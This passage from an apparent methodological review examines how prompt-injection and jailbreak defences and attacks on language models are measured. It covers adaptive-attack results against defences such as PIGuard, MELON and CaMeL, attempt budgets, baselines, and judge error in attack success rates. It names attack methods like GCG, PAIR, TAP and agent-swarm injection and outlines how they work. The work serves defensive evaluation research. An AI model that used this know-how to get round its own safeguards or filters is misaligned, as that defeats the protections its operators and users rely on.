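| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Median queries |
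|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

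GPT-5 Mini has a static attack success rate (ASR) of 0% without any defence, so a team could add a useless defence, test it on the standard list of attacks and report a perfect score.

The table also weakens the contrast between 1% and 95% for the two prompting defences. Their static ASR ranged from 0% to 28% depending on the model, so 1% is near the bottom of the range. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting hardly helped even in the static test, lowering the ASR only from 30% to 28%.

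Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences make models no more robust. This fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini spotlighting lowered the adaptive attack success rate from 75% to 47%. Each figure comes from a single run of a highly variable search, so chance may explain some of the 28-point difference, though probably not all of it. PIGuard did better than the other filters, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

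The twelve results from Nasr and colleagues support the claim that a low ASR on a static test is poor evidence of robustness. The results are more credible because two of the study's lead authors were testing ideas they had published themselves. Chawin Sitawarin is a co-author of StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff wrote the guide to prompt sandwiching that the study cites. The results don't give a failure rate for published defences, because Nasr and colleagues picked the twelve by hand, much as Tramèr and colleagues had picked the thirteen image defences. They also don't rank the defences. The tests followed each original paper's procedure where possible, so the benchmarks and definitions of success differ, and Nasr and colleagues say the numbers are not necessarily comparable.

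Schwinn and Geisler reached an attack success rate of 100% on both released Circuit Breakers models after making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026). *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that, in a 2025 study, Zhan and colleagues got past each of the eight prompt-injection defences they tested more than half the time.

### Whether the attacker's costs should count

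Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power. A designer might object that this is the wrong standard. Locks and alarms are useful even though a determined burglar can defeat them, and a defence that forced attackers to use ten times as much computing power would put many of them off.

They reply that they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how hard it is to break them. They accept that security can rest on how much computation an attack needs, as in cryptography, where breaking a cipher would take more computation than anyone can perform. But they see a big difference between that and a few days on rented hardware. If a cluster of graphics processors can get past a defence in 24 hours, they argue, the defence should not count as computationally hard to break. They also grant part of the objection, saying that filters are useful against unsophisticated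 or opportunistic attacks.

Their own results offer a better answer than the analogy with cryptography, because most of these defences added few queries to a successful attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries without a defence and between 14 and 46 with one. On GPT-5 Mini, no defence doubled the median. These medians exclude the scenarios in which the search failed, so they understate how much the defences slowed the attacks, but an attacker could still have made far more queries. The competition's prize fund was $500 per challenge.

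An attacker may also be able to reuse one injection against many victims. Hofer and colleagues found that an injection optimised on one set of tasks often worked on other tasks with the same model. Attacks developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5, though, so an attacker targeting a leading model generally has to develop the attack on that model directly.

The amount of computation still matters when attacking stronger models. With an ordinary amount, Hofer and colleagues' better attack had an ASR of 45.2% on a small model, Qwen3-4B, but only about 5% on GPT-5, or more with several attempts per task. A year after the twelve-defence study, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used teams of cooperating AI agents to attack several models, including Google's own Gemini 4 Argon. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack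 on Gemini 4 Argon, the attack failed in all 100 scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack on itself, the attack succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within the full 320.

The attackers' goals in these scenarios were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so the results don't show that the model would have done something dangerous. Google's protections outside the model were also switched off. But the results show how much a measured ASR can depend on the attacker. A paper that reported only the weaker attackers could have called the model perfectly robust, even though the strongest succeeded a third of the time. A defence paper that claims to make attacks harder therefore needs to report how much the ASR rises as the attacker puts in more effort.

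Another objection is that adaptive attackers belong to a different threat model. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist prompt injection, claims robustness only to injections written without reference to the defended model, and argues that adaptive attacks test a separate question. An adaptive attack would not refute this narrow claim. *RAISED* also reports trying an adaptive attack, which in most of its runs never found a partial success to build on. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness.

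### Replies from the designers and new defences

The designers of StruQ and Meta-SecAlign have largely accepted the criticism. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, who worked on both, also co-wrote *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026), which presents a newer defence. *SecOPD* states that static attacks overestimate robustness and that existing defences built into the model remain highly vulnerable to adaptive attacks. A 2026 revision of the Meta-SecAlign paper also describes that defence as an initial step towards secure agents, not a solution.

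Peng and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign on a newer model with three kinds of attack. The attack success rate was 28.9% under a combination of static attacks, 5.5% under a basic adaptive attack, and 94.0% under PISmith, which trains a separate attacking model for each defended model. PISmith's success rate against the model with no defence was 97.9%. An attack can therefore be adaptive and still be too weak to be a useful test. *PISmith* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a smaller version of Meta-SecAlign, where three search-based attacks averaged between 11% and 21% with one attempt per goal, while an earlier trained attacker reached 48%.

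SecOPD, the new defence, gives a model feedback on each token of its response during training, so that it learns which parts follow the user and which follow the injection. Its ASR under PISmith was 9.0%, a large improvement on 94.0%. But PISmith was the strongest attack that SecOPD's designers tried, and on AgentDojo they used only a static attack. The ASR there was 4.7% for SecOPD and 5.5% for Meta-SecAlign, which had looked strong until other researchers attacked it.

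Two other recent defences have held up in their designers' own adaptive tests. The hardest of six adaptive attacks had an ASR of at most 7.5% against the defence in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). Successful attacks needed a median of 19 rounds of optimisation, compared with 11 against Meta-SecAlign. A claim that a defence makes attacks take more work needs this kind of evidence, although a round means something different for each attack. *CoER* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other and reports ASRs between 0.00% and 0.17% on 1,187 cases. At least some of its test attackers came from the same training process, so an attacker developed independently might find weaknesses that they missed.

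### Defences outside the model

The twelve-defence study did not test CaMeL and similar systems, a promising group of defences. In these systems, the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so text planted there cannot change the plan. Nasr and colleagues skipped these defences because the study's attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such defences suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do. Five of the study's authors, including Carlini and Tramèr, had also helped design CaMeL, so it would be useful for someone else to test it.

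Some researchers have begun to test this group. *AutoDojo* (2026) presents a benchmark that rewrites its attacks to suit each defence, and CaMeL and ROPE did best on it. Both defences restrict where the details of an agent's actions may come from, instead of trying to recognise malicious text. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which checks each action against a set of rules before allowing it. Progent lowered the static ASR from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The researchers used a small, weak model and a single handwritten attack template, and they say the result is consistent with rules being harder to beat than filters but doesn't establish it.

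Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, while a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Most of the authors work at Swept AI, a company that sells AI security testing, and one is at the University of Michigan. They recommend keeping AI systems that handle sensitive operations away from the public until the systems' defences have been checked with tools like Swept AI's.

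Deep and colleagues tested the filter on a narrow task. They put three secrets, such as a database access ID, in a chatbot's system prompt, which holds a developer's hidden instructions to the model. An automated attacker sent messages meant to make the chatbot reveal them. The filter blocked any response that contained text from the system prompt, and the scoring also relied on exact matches, so the filter could hardly fail. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrased or encoded secret could get past both. This kind of filter also works only when the text to block is known in advance, so it would be little help against an injection that makes an agent send an email or a jailbreak that can succeed with many different wordings.

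The number of attacks is also unclear. Deep and colleagues describe three runs of 5,000 attacks on the output filter alone and three more on all the defences combined, which makes 15,000 attacks on each and 30,000 in total.

Among the defences without the output filter, only the unprotected baseline had been fully compromised after 250 attacks on each. When the attacks continued, all five individual defences without the filter leaked the secrets, after 39 to 277 rounds of ten attacks. But when Deep and colleagues combined all the defences except the output filter, 5,000 attacks produced only 23 leaks, none scoring above 0.10. A single leaked secret would have scored 0.30, so the combination protected all three secrets without the filter.

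## Attempt budgets and baselines

When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, the attack success rate (ASR) was 13% with 150 queries and 34% with 320. If one paper reported 13% for its attack and another reported 34% for a rival attack, the difference might come entirely from their query budgets.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability, which is the estimand. To define that probability, a team has to settle which responses count as a success, which population of requests the test requests stand for, and the conditions of the attack, including how many tries the attacker gets. In symbols,

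$$\alpha = \Pr_{q \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(q, r) = 1\,\big]$$

where $q$ is a request drawn from the population $\mathcal{D}$, $r$ is the response that the attack obtains under the stated conditions, and $s$ is the true success criterion, as an ideal expert would apply it. An experiment replaces $\mathcal{D}$ with a list of perhaps 100 requests and $s$ with a judge, and the resulting ASR is the estimate.

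They argue that comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the probabilities the ASRs estimate are worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR estimates its probability accurately. An ASR can fail the second condition if the judge makes different mistakes on different models or if the test requests are harmless.

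Suppose the film studio tests two ways of getting its chatbot to reveal the ending, and allows one message per goal for the first and fifty for the second. Even with a perfect judge and a million test goals, the two ASRs would estimate different things. Confidence intervals would not reveal the problem, because they describe only sampling error.

An ASR counts goals rather than attempts, so a goal achieved once in 392 attempts can count as much as one achieved on every attempt. A team can therefore raise its ASR just by changing the rule for when a goal counts as achieved.

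### How extra tries raise the rate

Suppose each try on a request succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent. One try fails with probability $1-p$, so $K$ tries all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 90 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.6% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 59.5% | 98.1% |
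| 10% | 10% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

An attack that works on 1% of independent attempts has an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% if it is allowed one attempt and 98% if it is allowed 392. The same arithmetic applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed responses, and its mistakes are independent, it will pass at least one of 392 failed responses 98% of the time.

The figure of 392 comes from a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. They proposed an attack called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. They compared it with GCG, a well-known gradient attack, on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31, and they concluded that their method was more effective.

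Chouldechova and colleagues showed that the two success rates, 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, measure different things. For Generation Exploitation, the team had collected 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. For GCG, the team ran 500 optimisation steps per request and collected a single response. So 0.89 is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while 0.31 is the chance that a single response does. If every request were equally difficult, a success rate of 0.6% per response would be enough to reach 0.89.

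GCG had advantages in the comparison too. It needs access to the model's gradients and uses a lot of computation on its 500 steps, so Generation Exploitation might well be the easier way to get a harmful response. But the two ASRs can't show this, because the experiment didn't equalise the computation or the number of responses. For a closer match, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest taking 392 of the prompts that GCG produces along the way and counting the request as a success if any of them works.

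They also reran the Generation Exploitation experiment with 49 responses per request at each setting. With one response per request, the ASR on the 13B model stayed at about 0.2, except at the highest temperatures (temperature is the main setting for randomness). This is lower than GCG's 0.31, although the figures come from different experiments. When they counted a request as successful if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the ASR rose with temperature. Most of the settings' apparent benefit on this model therefore came from combining varied responses with many tries. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the one-response ASR rose more clearly with temperature.

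### Requests differ in difficulty

The attack success rate (ASR) for 49 tries can rise while the ASR for one try stays the same. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The ASR is then 20% however many tries the attacker gets. If each request instead has a 20% chance per try, the ASR is still 20% for one try but almost 100% for 49. Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature moved Llama 2 towards the second case. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but fewer had practically no chance.

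The ASR for $K$ tries therefore depends on how the success chances vary between requests:

$$\text{ASR}(K) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^K\big]$$

where the average is over requests. To predict this figure for large budgets, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that $p$ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. For large $K$ this gives

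$$\text{ASR}(K) \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,K^{-a}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The share of unbroken requests shrinks more slowly than it would if all requests were equally difficult, because the ones that remain are the hard ones. Suppose $a$ is 0.4 and an attack reaches 70% after 100 tries. Ten times as many tries multiply the remaining 30% by $10^{-0.4}$, or about 0.4, so the ASR after 1,000 tries is about 88%.

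Feng and colleagues checked such predictions against real runs of 1,000 tries. In one run, an attack that randomly alters the text of each request succeeded on 92.6% of requests against GPT-4.1-mini. The simple formula, using each request's chance of success estimated from 100 tries, predicted only 77.2%. It gives a request that fails all 100 tries no chance of success, although a request with a 1% chance per try would fail 100 times in a row 37% of the time. The Beta method predicted 89.4%. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, it reduced the average error from 12.04 points to 1.66.

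The Beta distribution doesn't suit every attack. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied it to another attack based on repeated sampling, and found that a large share of requests never succeeded in 100 tries while others succeeded on nearly every try. No single Beta curve could fit both groups, so the paper added a separate group of requests with no chance of success. But 100 tries can't show whether a request in that group is impossible or just very hard, and predictions for much larger budgets depend on which it is.

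### Rankings at different budgets

Which of two attacks does better may depend on how many tries each gets. Feng and colleagues found that ADV-LLM, which uses a model trained to write attacks, beat random alteration on GPT-4.1-mini when each got one try, but random alteration was ahead by 15 tries.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reran eleven published attacks with the same limit on responses from the target model. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses a helper model to search for prompts, had a success rate of 60.5% after five responses, compared with 43.5% for randomly altering the prompt. After 100 responses, random alteration led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Two papers that set different limits could therefore accurately report opposite rankings.

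Nguyen and colleagues saw a larger reversal on Vicuna, an older open model. In their main test, an attack called DeepInception scored 32% with one response per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses. When they allowed each attack up to five responses, DeepInception scored 66% and the rewriting attack scored 16%.

The number of responses may not explain the whole change, because Nguyen and colleagues also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one. They ran each version once, on 50 requests, and don't claim statistical significance. The choice of requests alone is unlikely to explain gaps this wide, but without repeat runs, the variation between runs is unknown.

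Researchers also disagree about what the budget should measure. He and colleagues count responses from the target model because every black-box attack needs them and anyone can count them. Companies also limit how many requests a user may send, and may suspend accounts that keep sending suspicious ones. However, this count leaves out work done outside the target model. ReNeLLM had the highest average ASR in their main test, 98.7%, with an average of only 3.9 responses from the target. It needs few responses because it has a helper model rewrite the prompt repeatedly before sending it. In a separate test on GPT-5, it called the helper an average of 26 times per request.

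*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) instead adds up all the computation an attack causes, including by the target, the helper model and the judge, plus any gradients. This lets researchers compare GCG with an attack that only sends messages, but outsiders have to guess how much computation a closed model uses. Which measure is better depends on the threat model. Someone attacking a company's chatbot may run out of accounts first, while someone attacking a downloaded model is limited mainly by hardware.

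### Configurations and repeat runs

Most attacks have settings, such as which prompt template to use or how many rounds of revision to allow. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 requests with many combinations of settings. The last column of the table shows the share of requests on which at least one combination succeeded.

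| Attack and target model | Configurations | Average ASR | Best single ASR | Any configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The last two columns differ by 18 to 33 points. Maple and colleagues conclude that different configurations work on different requests, so a developer who looks only at the best one will underestimate the danger.

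However, trying 36 configurations also takes 36 tries, and they didn't test the best configuration with the same number. In the PAIR results on Mistral-7B, for example, the three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests with one round of revision, and at least one of them succeeded on 48%. If three tries with those success rates were independent, at least one would succeed 49% of the time. The gain could therefore come from having three tries. Finding out whether using different templates helps would require giving the best template three tries.

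The gap between the average and the best configuration doesn't have this problem. An attacker will use whatever works best, so the best figure is meaningful, as Maple and colleagues accept. But the attacker has to find that configuration first, so the average matters too. If researchers choose the best configuration using the same requests on which they report the ASR, some of its lead may also be luck. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish between ASRs measured on the requests used for tuning and ASRs measured on new ones.

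These differences are easy to miss because papers use the same term for different measures. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which any attempt works, while the paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer attack uses it for the ASR of the best single template across all requests. The last two columns of the table above show these two measures.

Results can also vary between runs of the same configuration. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), who work at Qualcomm, open their paper with a jailbreak prompt that worked in 5 of 10 attempts, although the method behind it had a reported ASR of 80%. The two figures aren't directly comparable. The 80% came from a different model and measured the share of requests on which the method succeeded, while 5 in 10 is how often a single prompt worked. If one success is enough to count a request as broken, a method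 can have a high ASR even if its prompts are unreliable.

If a prompt works half the time, the chance that it works at least once in ten attempts is 99.9%, and the chance that it works all ten times is 0.1%. An attacker who needs one answer cares more about the first figure, while someone who wants to pass the prompt on to others cares more about the second. Either is reasonable to report, but a paper has to state which.

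Monteuuis and colleagues counted a success only if the judge gave the same harmful verdict ten times out of ten. This lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points compared with a single verdict, but didn't change the ranking of the attacks. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge, so it reflects inconsistent judging more than unreliable jailbreaks. When they repeated whole attacks with different random seeds, most ASRs varied by up to 20 points, and the ASR for one combination of attack and judge varied by up to 50. But their test set had only ten requests, so a single changed verdict moved the ASR by 10 points.

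### What to compare an attack with

The simplest baseline for a jailbreak is to send the original request unchanged. Many papers report how often this works, but if the new attack gets fifty tries and the unchanged request gets one, a higher success rate for the attack may be due to the extra tries.

A large survey by Junjie Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Chouldechova and colleagues found that it gave the methods about 50 tries per request, but only one try to requests sent unchanged, without a jailbreak. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the survey, the best method scored 0.88, most of the others scored below 0.6, and the unchanged requests scored 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unchanged request 50 times, the score rose to 0.83.

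This doesn't prove that the best method is useless. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge, which they expected to agree largely with the original, and a temperature of 2.0, which makes the model's responses much more random than usual. Many of the survey's 160 requests were also not clearly harmful, so a model might answer them without any attack. Even if the judge and temperature had matched, a gap of 0.05 on 160 requests could easily be due to chance. Still, the result gives good reason to doubt that the more elaborate methods add much on this model, and their designers need to show that they do.

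Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. When they made each of 50 requests once, Llama 2 7B complied with none of them, according to all three judges. When they made each request 100 times, the ASR was 100% according to a word list, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to a language-model judge. An informal check by hand gave about 42%.

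The best of the eight attacks on Llama 2 scored only 30% with the language-model judge. But that attack had one response per request and the baseline had more, so the unequal budgets favoured the baseline here. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting results for unchanged requests twice, once with a single try and once with as many tries as the attack gets. The first figure shows how the model usually responds. Comparing the second with the attack's result separates the benefit of a better prompt from the benefit of asking again.

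Repetition seems to help less against newer models. In tests by He and colleagues, random alteration had an average success rate of 81.3% with up to 100 responses on five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and beat six of the seven attacks that relied on a helper model. With up to 20 responses on a different set of requests, its success rate was only 7% on GPT-5, 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 50%, 12% and 43% for TAP. A cleverly written prompt can therefore work far better than repetition, but a paper can only show this if it includes repetition as a baseline.

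A fair comparison with an older attack also requires equal tuning. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) gave the new method and its rivals the same 300 rounds of optimisation, the same target models and the same scoring rule. This is better than letting each method keep its own budget. But the paper ran most of the rivals with their released default settings, which may not suit the new models and requests. One rival's schedule was designed for much longer runs, so the paper shortened it to about 15% of its original length.

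In results from Maple and colleagues, bijection learning scored anywhere from 0% to 81% on Mistral-7B, depending on its settings. A team that used it as a baseline could therefore make a new attack look impressive or pointless by choosing which settings to use.

### What to compare a defence with

The first baseline for a defence is the same model without it. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested a defence that paraphrases each prompt before the model reads it. With the defence, the attack success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. These figures are provisional because they come from a simple rule-based judge, but they show why each model needs its own baseline.

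Defences also need testing at more than one attempt budget. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports how an undefended model, a new defence and several rivals performed against random alteration attacks with 1,200 to 7,200 tries per request. At 7,200 tries, the ASR on Llama 2 7B was 98% without a defence and 14% with the new one. The ASR against one rival, RT, rose from 40.7% at 1,200 tries to 58.0% at 7,200, so a test that stopped early would have made it look stronger. On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the new defence lowered the ASR from 82% to 12%, but two rivals did slightly better, at 8% and 10%. These figures may overstate how robust the defences are, because random alteration isn't an adaptive attack.

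Evaluators should also compare a defence with the simplest alternative that might work. If the film studio spends months retraining its chatbot to keep the murderer's identity secret, it should check whether a filter that blocks the murderer's name does just as well. In Deep and colleagues' test of chatbot secrets, a simple output filter did better than every defence that relied on the model. The task suited the filter unusually well, but a designer needs to know that before building something more complicated for the same task.

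A low ASR also means little without a measure of how much the defence reduces the model's usefulness, since a chatbot that refuses every message has an ASR of 0%. This problem is usually called over-refusal, and the simplest measure of it is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The undefended model needs the same test, because it may already refuse some of them. The harmless requests should also include some that resemble attacks. The studio's chatbot, for instance, ought to answer a parent who asks whether the ending will frighten a small child.

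Even a filter that rarely blocks harmless messages can affect many people, because most messages are not attacks. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are attacks. A filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages will stop 950 attacks and 9,990 harmless messages, or more than ten harmless messages for every attack it stops. A paper that tested the filter on 100 attacks and 100 harmless messages would report rates of 95% and 1%, which both look excellent.

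For agents, the equivalent drawback is that they complete fewer ordinary tasks. The filter PIGuard nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, but it also had the lowest attack success rate against adaptive attacks on that model. A table that showed only attack success rates would therefore have made it look like the best choice.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, point out that many defences also take a lot of computation, either to retrain the model or to run it several times for each message, which makes every reply slower and more expensive. They argue that the usual evaluation frameworks measure performance only by attack success rate (ASR). Their own framework scores defences on three measures and attacks on seven, and they report that results on these measures often contradict conclusions drawn from ASR alone.

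### How often papers supply these comparisons

None of these studies counts how many papers give a matched baseline, so the evidence is mostly the impressions of researchers who have read widely. According to He and colleagues, many evaluations keep each attack's original budget even when they use a shared benchmark. Maple and colleagues say that papers on new attacks often compare them with a single configuration of an older attack. Both teams are promoting their own way of measuring attacks, and He and colleagues are also promoting a new attack, so both have some incentive to describe current practice as poor.

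Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that papers often define attack success rate ambiguously and omit its calculation from their published code. That would make it difficult even to count the papers that gave the baseline as many tries as the new method, because readers can't compare the two numbers if a paper doesn't report them.

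## Who decides that an attack succeeded

An attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the judge, because a jailbreak produces free text that someone or something has to interpret. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) ran eight published judges on the same 330 responses, about 22% of which people had labelled as successful jailbreaks. The ASR was 0% with one judge and 92% with another.

### Kinds of judge

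The simplest judge is a word list. It usually contains refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and any response without one counts as a success. If a user tries to make the film studio's chatbot reveal the ending, the reply "The film, the film, the film" would count as a success, and "I'm sorry to spoil it, but the gardener did it" would count as a failure. Some lists look for agreeable words such as "Sure" instead, so a response that starts with "Sure" and then declines counts as a success.

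A trained classifier learns to judge responses from labelled examples. The best known comes with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests published in 2024. Classifiers recognise what a response is about better than word lists do, but they can misjudge text unlike their training examples. *JailbreakBench* (2024) tested HarmBench's classifier on a set that included 100 harmless examples, and the classifier wrongly flagged 26.8% of the responses that were not jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues describe another classifier that flagged responses containing only an end-of-text marker, so its designers had to filter those responses out.

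A prompted judge is a general language model with written instructions for grading. Researchers can give it any criterion, but its verdicts vary with the model and the wording of the instructions. Some models also refuse to grade harmful text, as Llama 3 8B often did in the JailbreakBench tests.

Rubric scoring splits the verdict into smaller questions. StrongREJECT, a widely used rubric, asks whether the response is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. The score is

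$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the response is. A refusal scores 0 and a detailed, persuasive answer scores 1. The rubric doesn't ask whether the answer is true, so a chatbot that confidently made up an ending could also score 1.

Researchers usually check the other judges against people's judgements, but people disagree too. Three experts agreed on about 95% of the responses in JailbreakBench. In *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts agreed on 93.4% of 700 responses.

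The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that readers can't adjust for the choice of judge by assuming that some kinds are always stricter than others. The translated requests that scored 96.0% with a word list and 2.7% with the StrongREJECT rubric scored 62.7% with a trained classifier. But DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in a story, scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, since judges may define success differently. They hadn't formally validated their rubric judge, although their reading of the translated responses supports the low score it gave them.

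### What 37 papers used

Huang, Wang and colleagues surveyed how 37 jailbreak papers that were highly cited or published at leading conferences since 2022 judged whether an attack succeeded. Many used more than one kind of judge. At least 17 used a word list, 16 used a prompted GPT model, 11 used a classifier or another model trained for the task, and five used people.

Huang, Wang and colleagues write that most of this work still relies on word lists. Their table shows that word lists were the most common choice, but slightly under half of the papers used them. Only three papers relied on a word list alone, including the one that introduced GCG, which many later papers use as a baseline. Huang, Wang and colleagues suspect that researchers keep using the word list because earlier papers did and they want comparable numbers. The papers with prompted or trained judges have a different problem,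 which is that they used many different models as judges, from Vicuna-13B to GPT-4.

### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. A response can add to the reported ASR by being a real success that the judge catches, which has probability $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha$, or by being a failure that it wrongly passes, which has probability $\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$. With one response per goal, the expected result is therefore

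$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable models can appear different. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against both models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on model A, and a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on model B. For 100 responses from each model, this gives:

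| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes that the judge counts | 45 | 38 |
| Failures that the judge wrongly counts | 15 | 8 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Reported ASR | 60% | 46% |

A paper could report the judge's accuracy on each model separately and still conclude that model B is safer. The judge's errors can also reverse a ranking. If attacks on model A succeeded 40% of the time and the judge's error rates stayed the same, model A's reported ASR would be 54%, still higher than model B's 46%.

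Real judges make different mistakes on different models and attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's way of responding safely for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also suggest that attacks that add nonsense strings to a request may produce more garbled or invented answers, which some judges count as successes.

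*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks models by how well they resist attacks, reports its automated judge's error rates by topic. On 600 responses, the judge agreed with human labels 89.0% of the time, with a false positive rate of 2.3%, and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. It missed 33% of them in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity. If attacks actually succeeded 40% of the time on both topics, and the false positive rate was 2.3% on both, the leaderboard would report success rates of about 28% for biology and 37% for cybersecurity, so models would look safer on biology only because the judge missed more of the successful attacks there.

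### Working back to the true rate

If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true success rate:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

For model A, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 0.50. With the leaderboard's overall error rates, a reported ASR of 30% would mean a true rate of about 37%.

The correction becomes unreliable when the TPR and FPR are close together, because it divides by the difference between them. One of the eight judges that Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested flagged 98.6% of real successes as successes, but also 90.7% of failures. With that judge, a change of two points in the reported ASR would move the estimate by 25 points. If the two rates are equal, the ASR contains no information about $\alpha$.

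The formula also needs error rates that apply to the responses in question. A team that borrows them from an older paper assumes that its own attack and target model produce the same error rates. Sometimes the result shows that this is false, for instance when the reported ASR is lower than the borrowed FPR and the estimate comes out well below zero. More often, the estimate will be wrong but plausible. If an attack gets many tries per goal, error rates for single responses aren't enough, because the chance of at least one mistake grows with each try.

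Some papers report judge error in a way that hides how much it depends on the true ASR. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which presents an attack carried out over a long conversation, checked its judge against labels from two cybersecurity PhD students on 279 conversations. It estimates an FPR of about 0.12 and a miss rate of about 0.15, and says these translate to an error of about 2.5 points in the ASR. By the formula, the expected error is that small only if the true ASR is between about 35% and 54%. The measured ASR would be about 12% if the attack never succeeded, and about 78% if it succeeded 90% of the time.

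### The same responses under different judges

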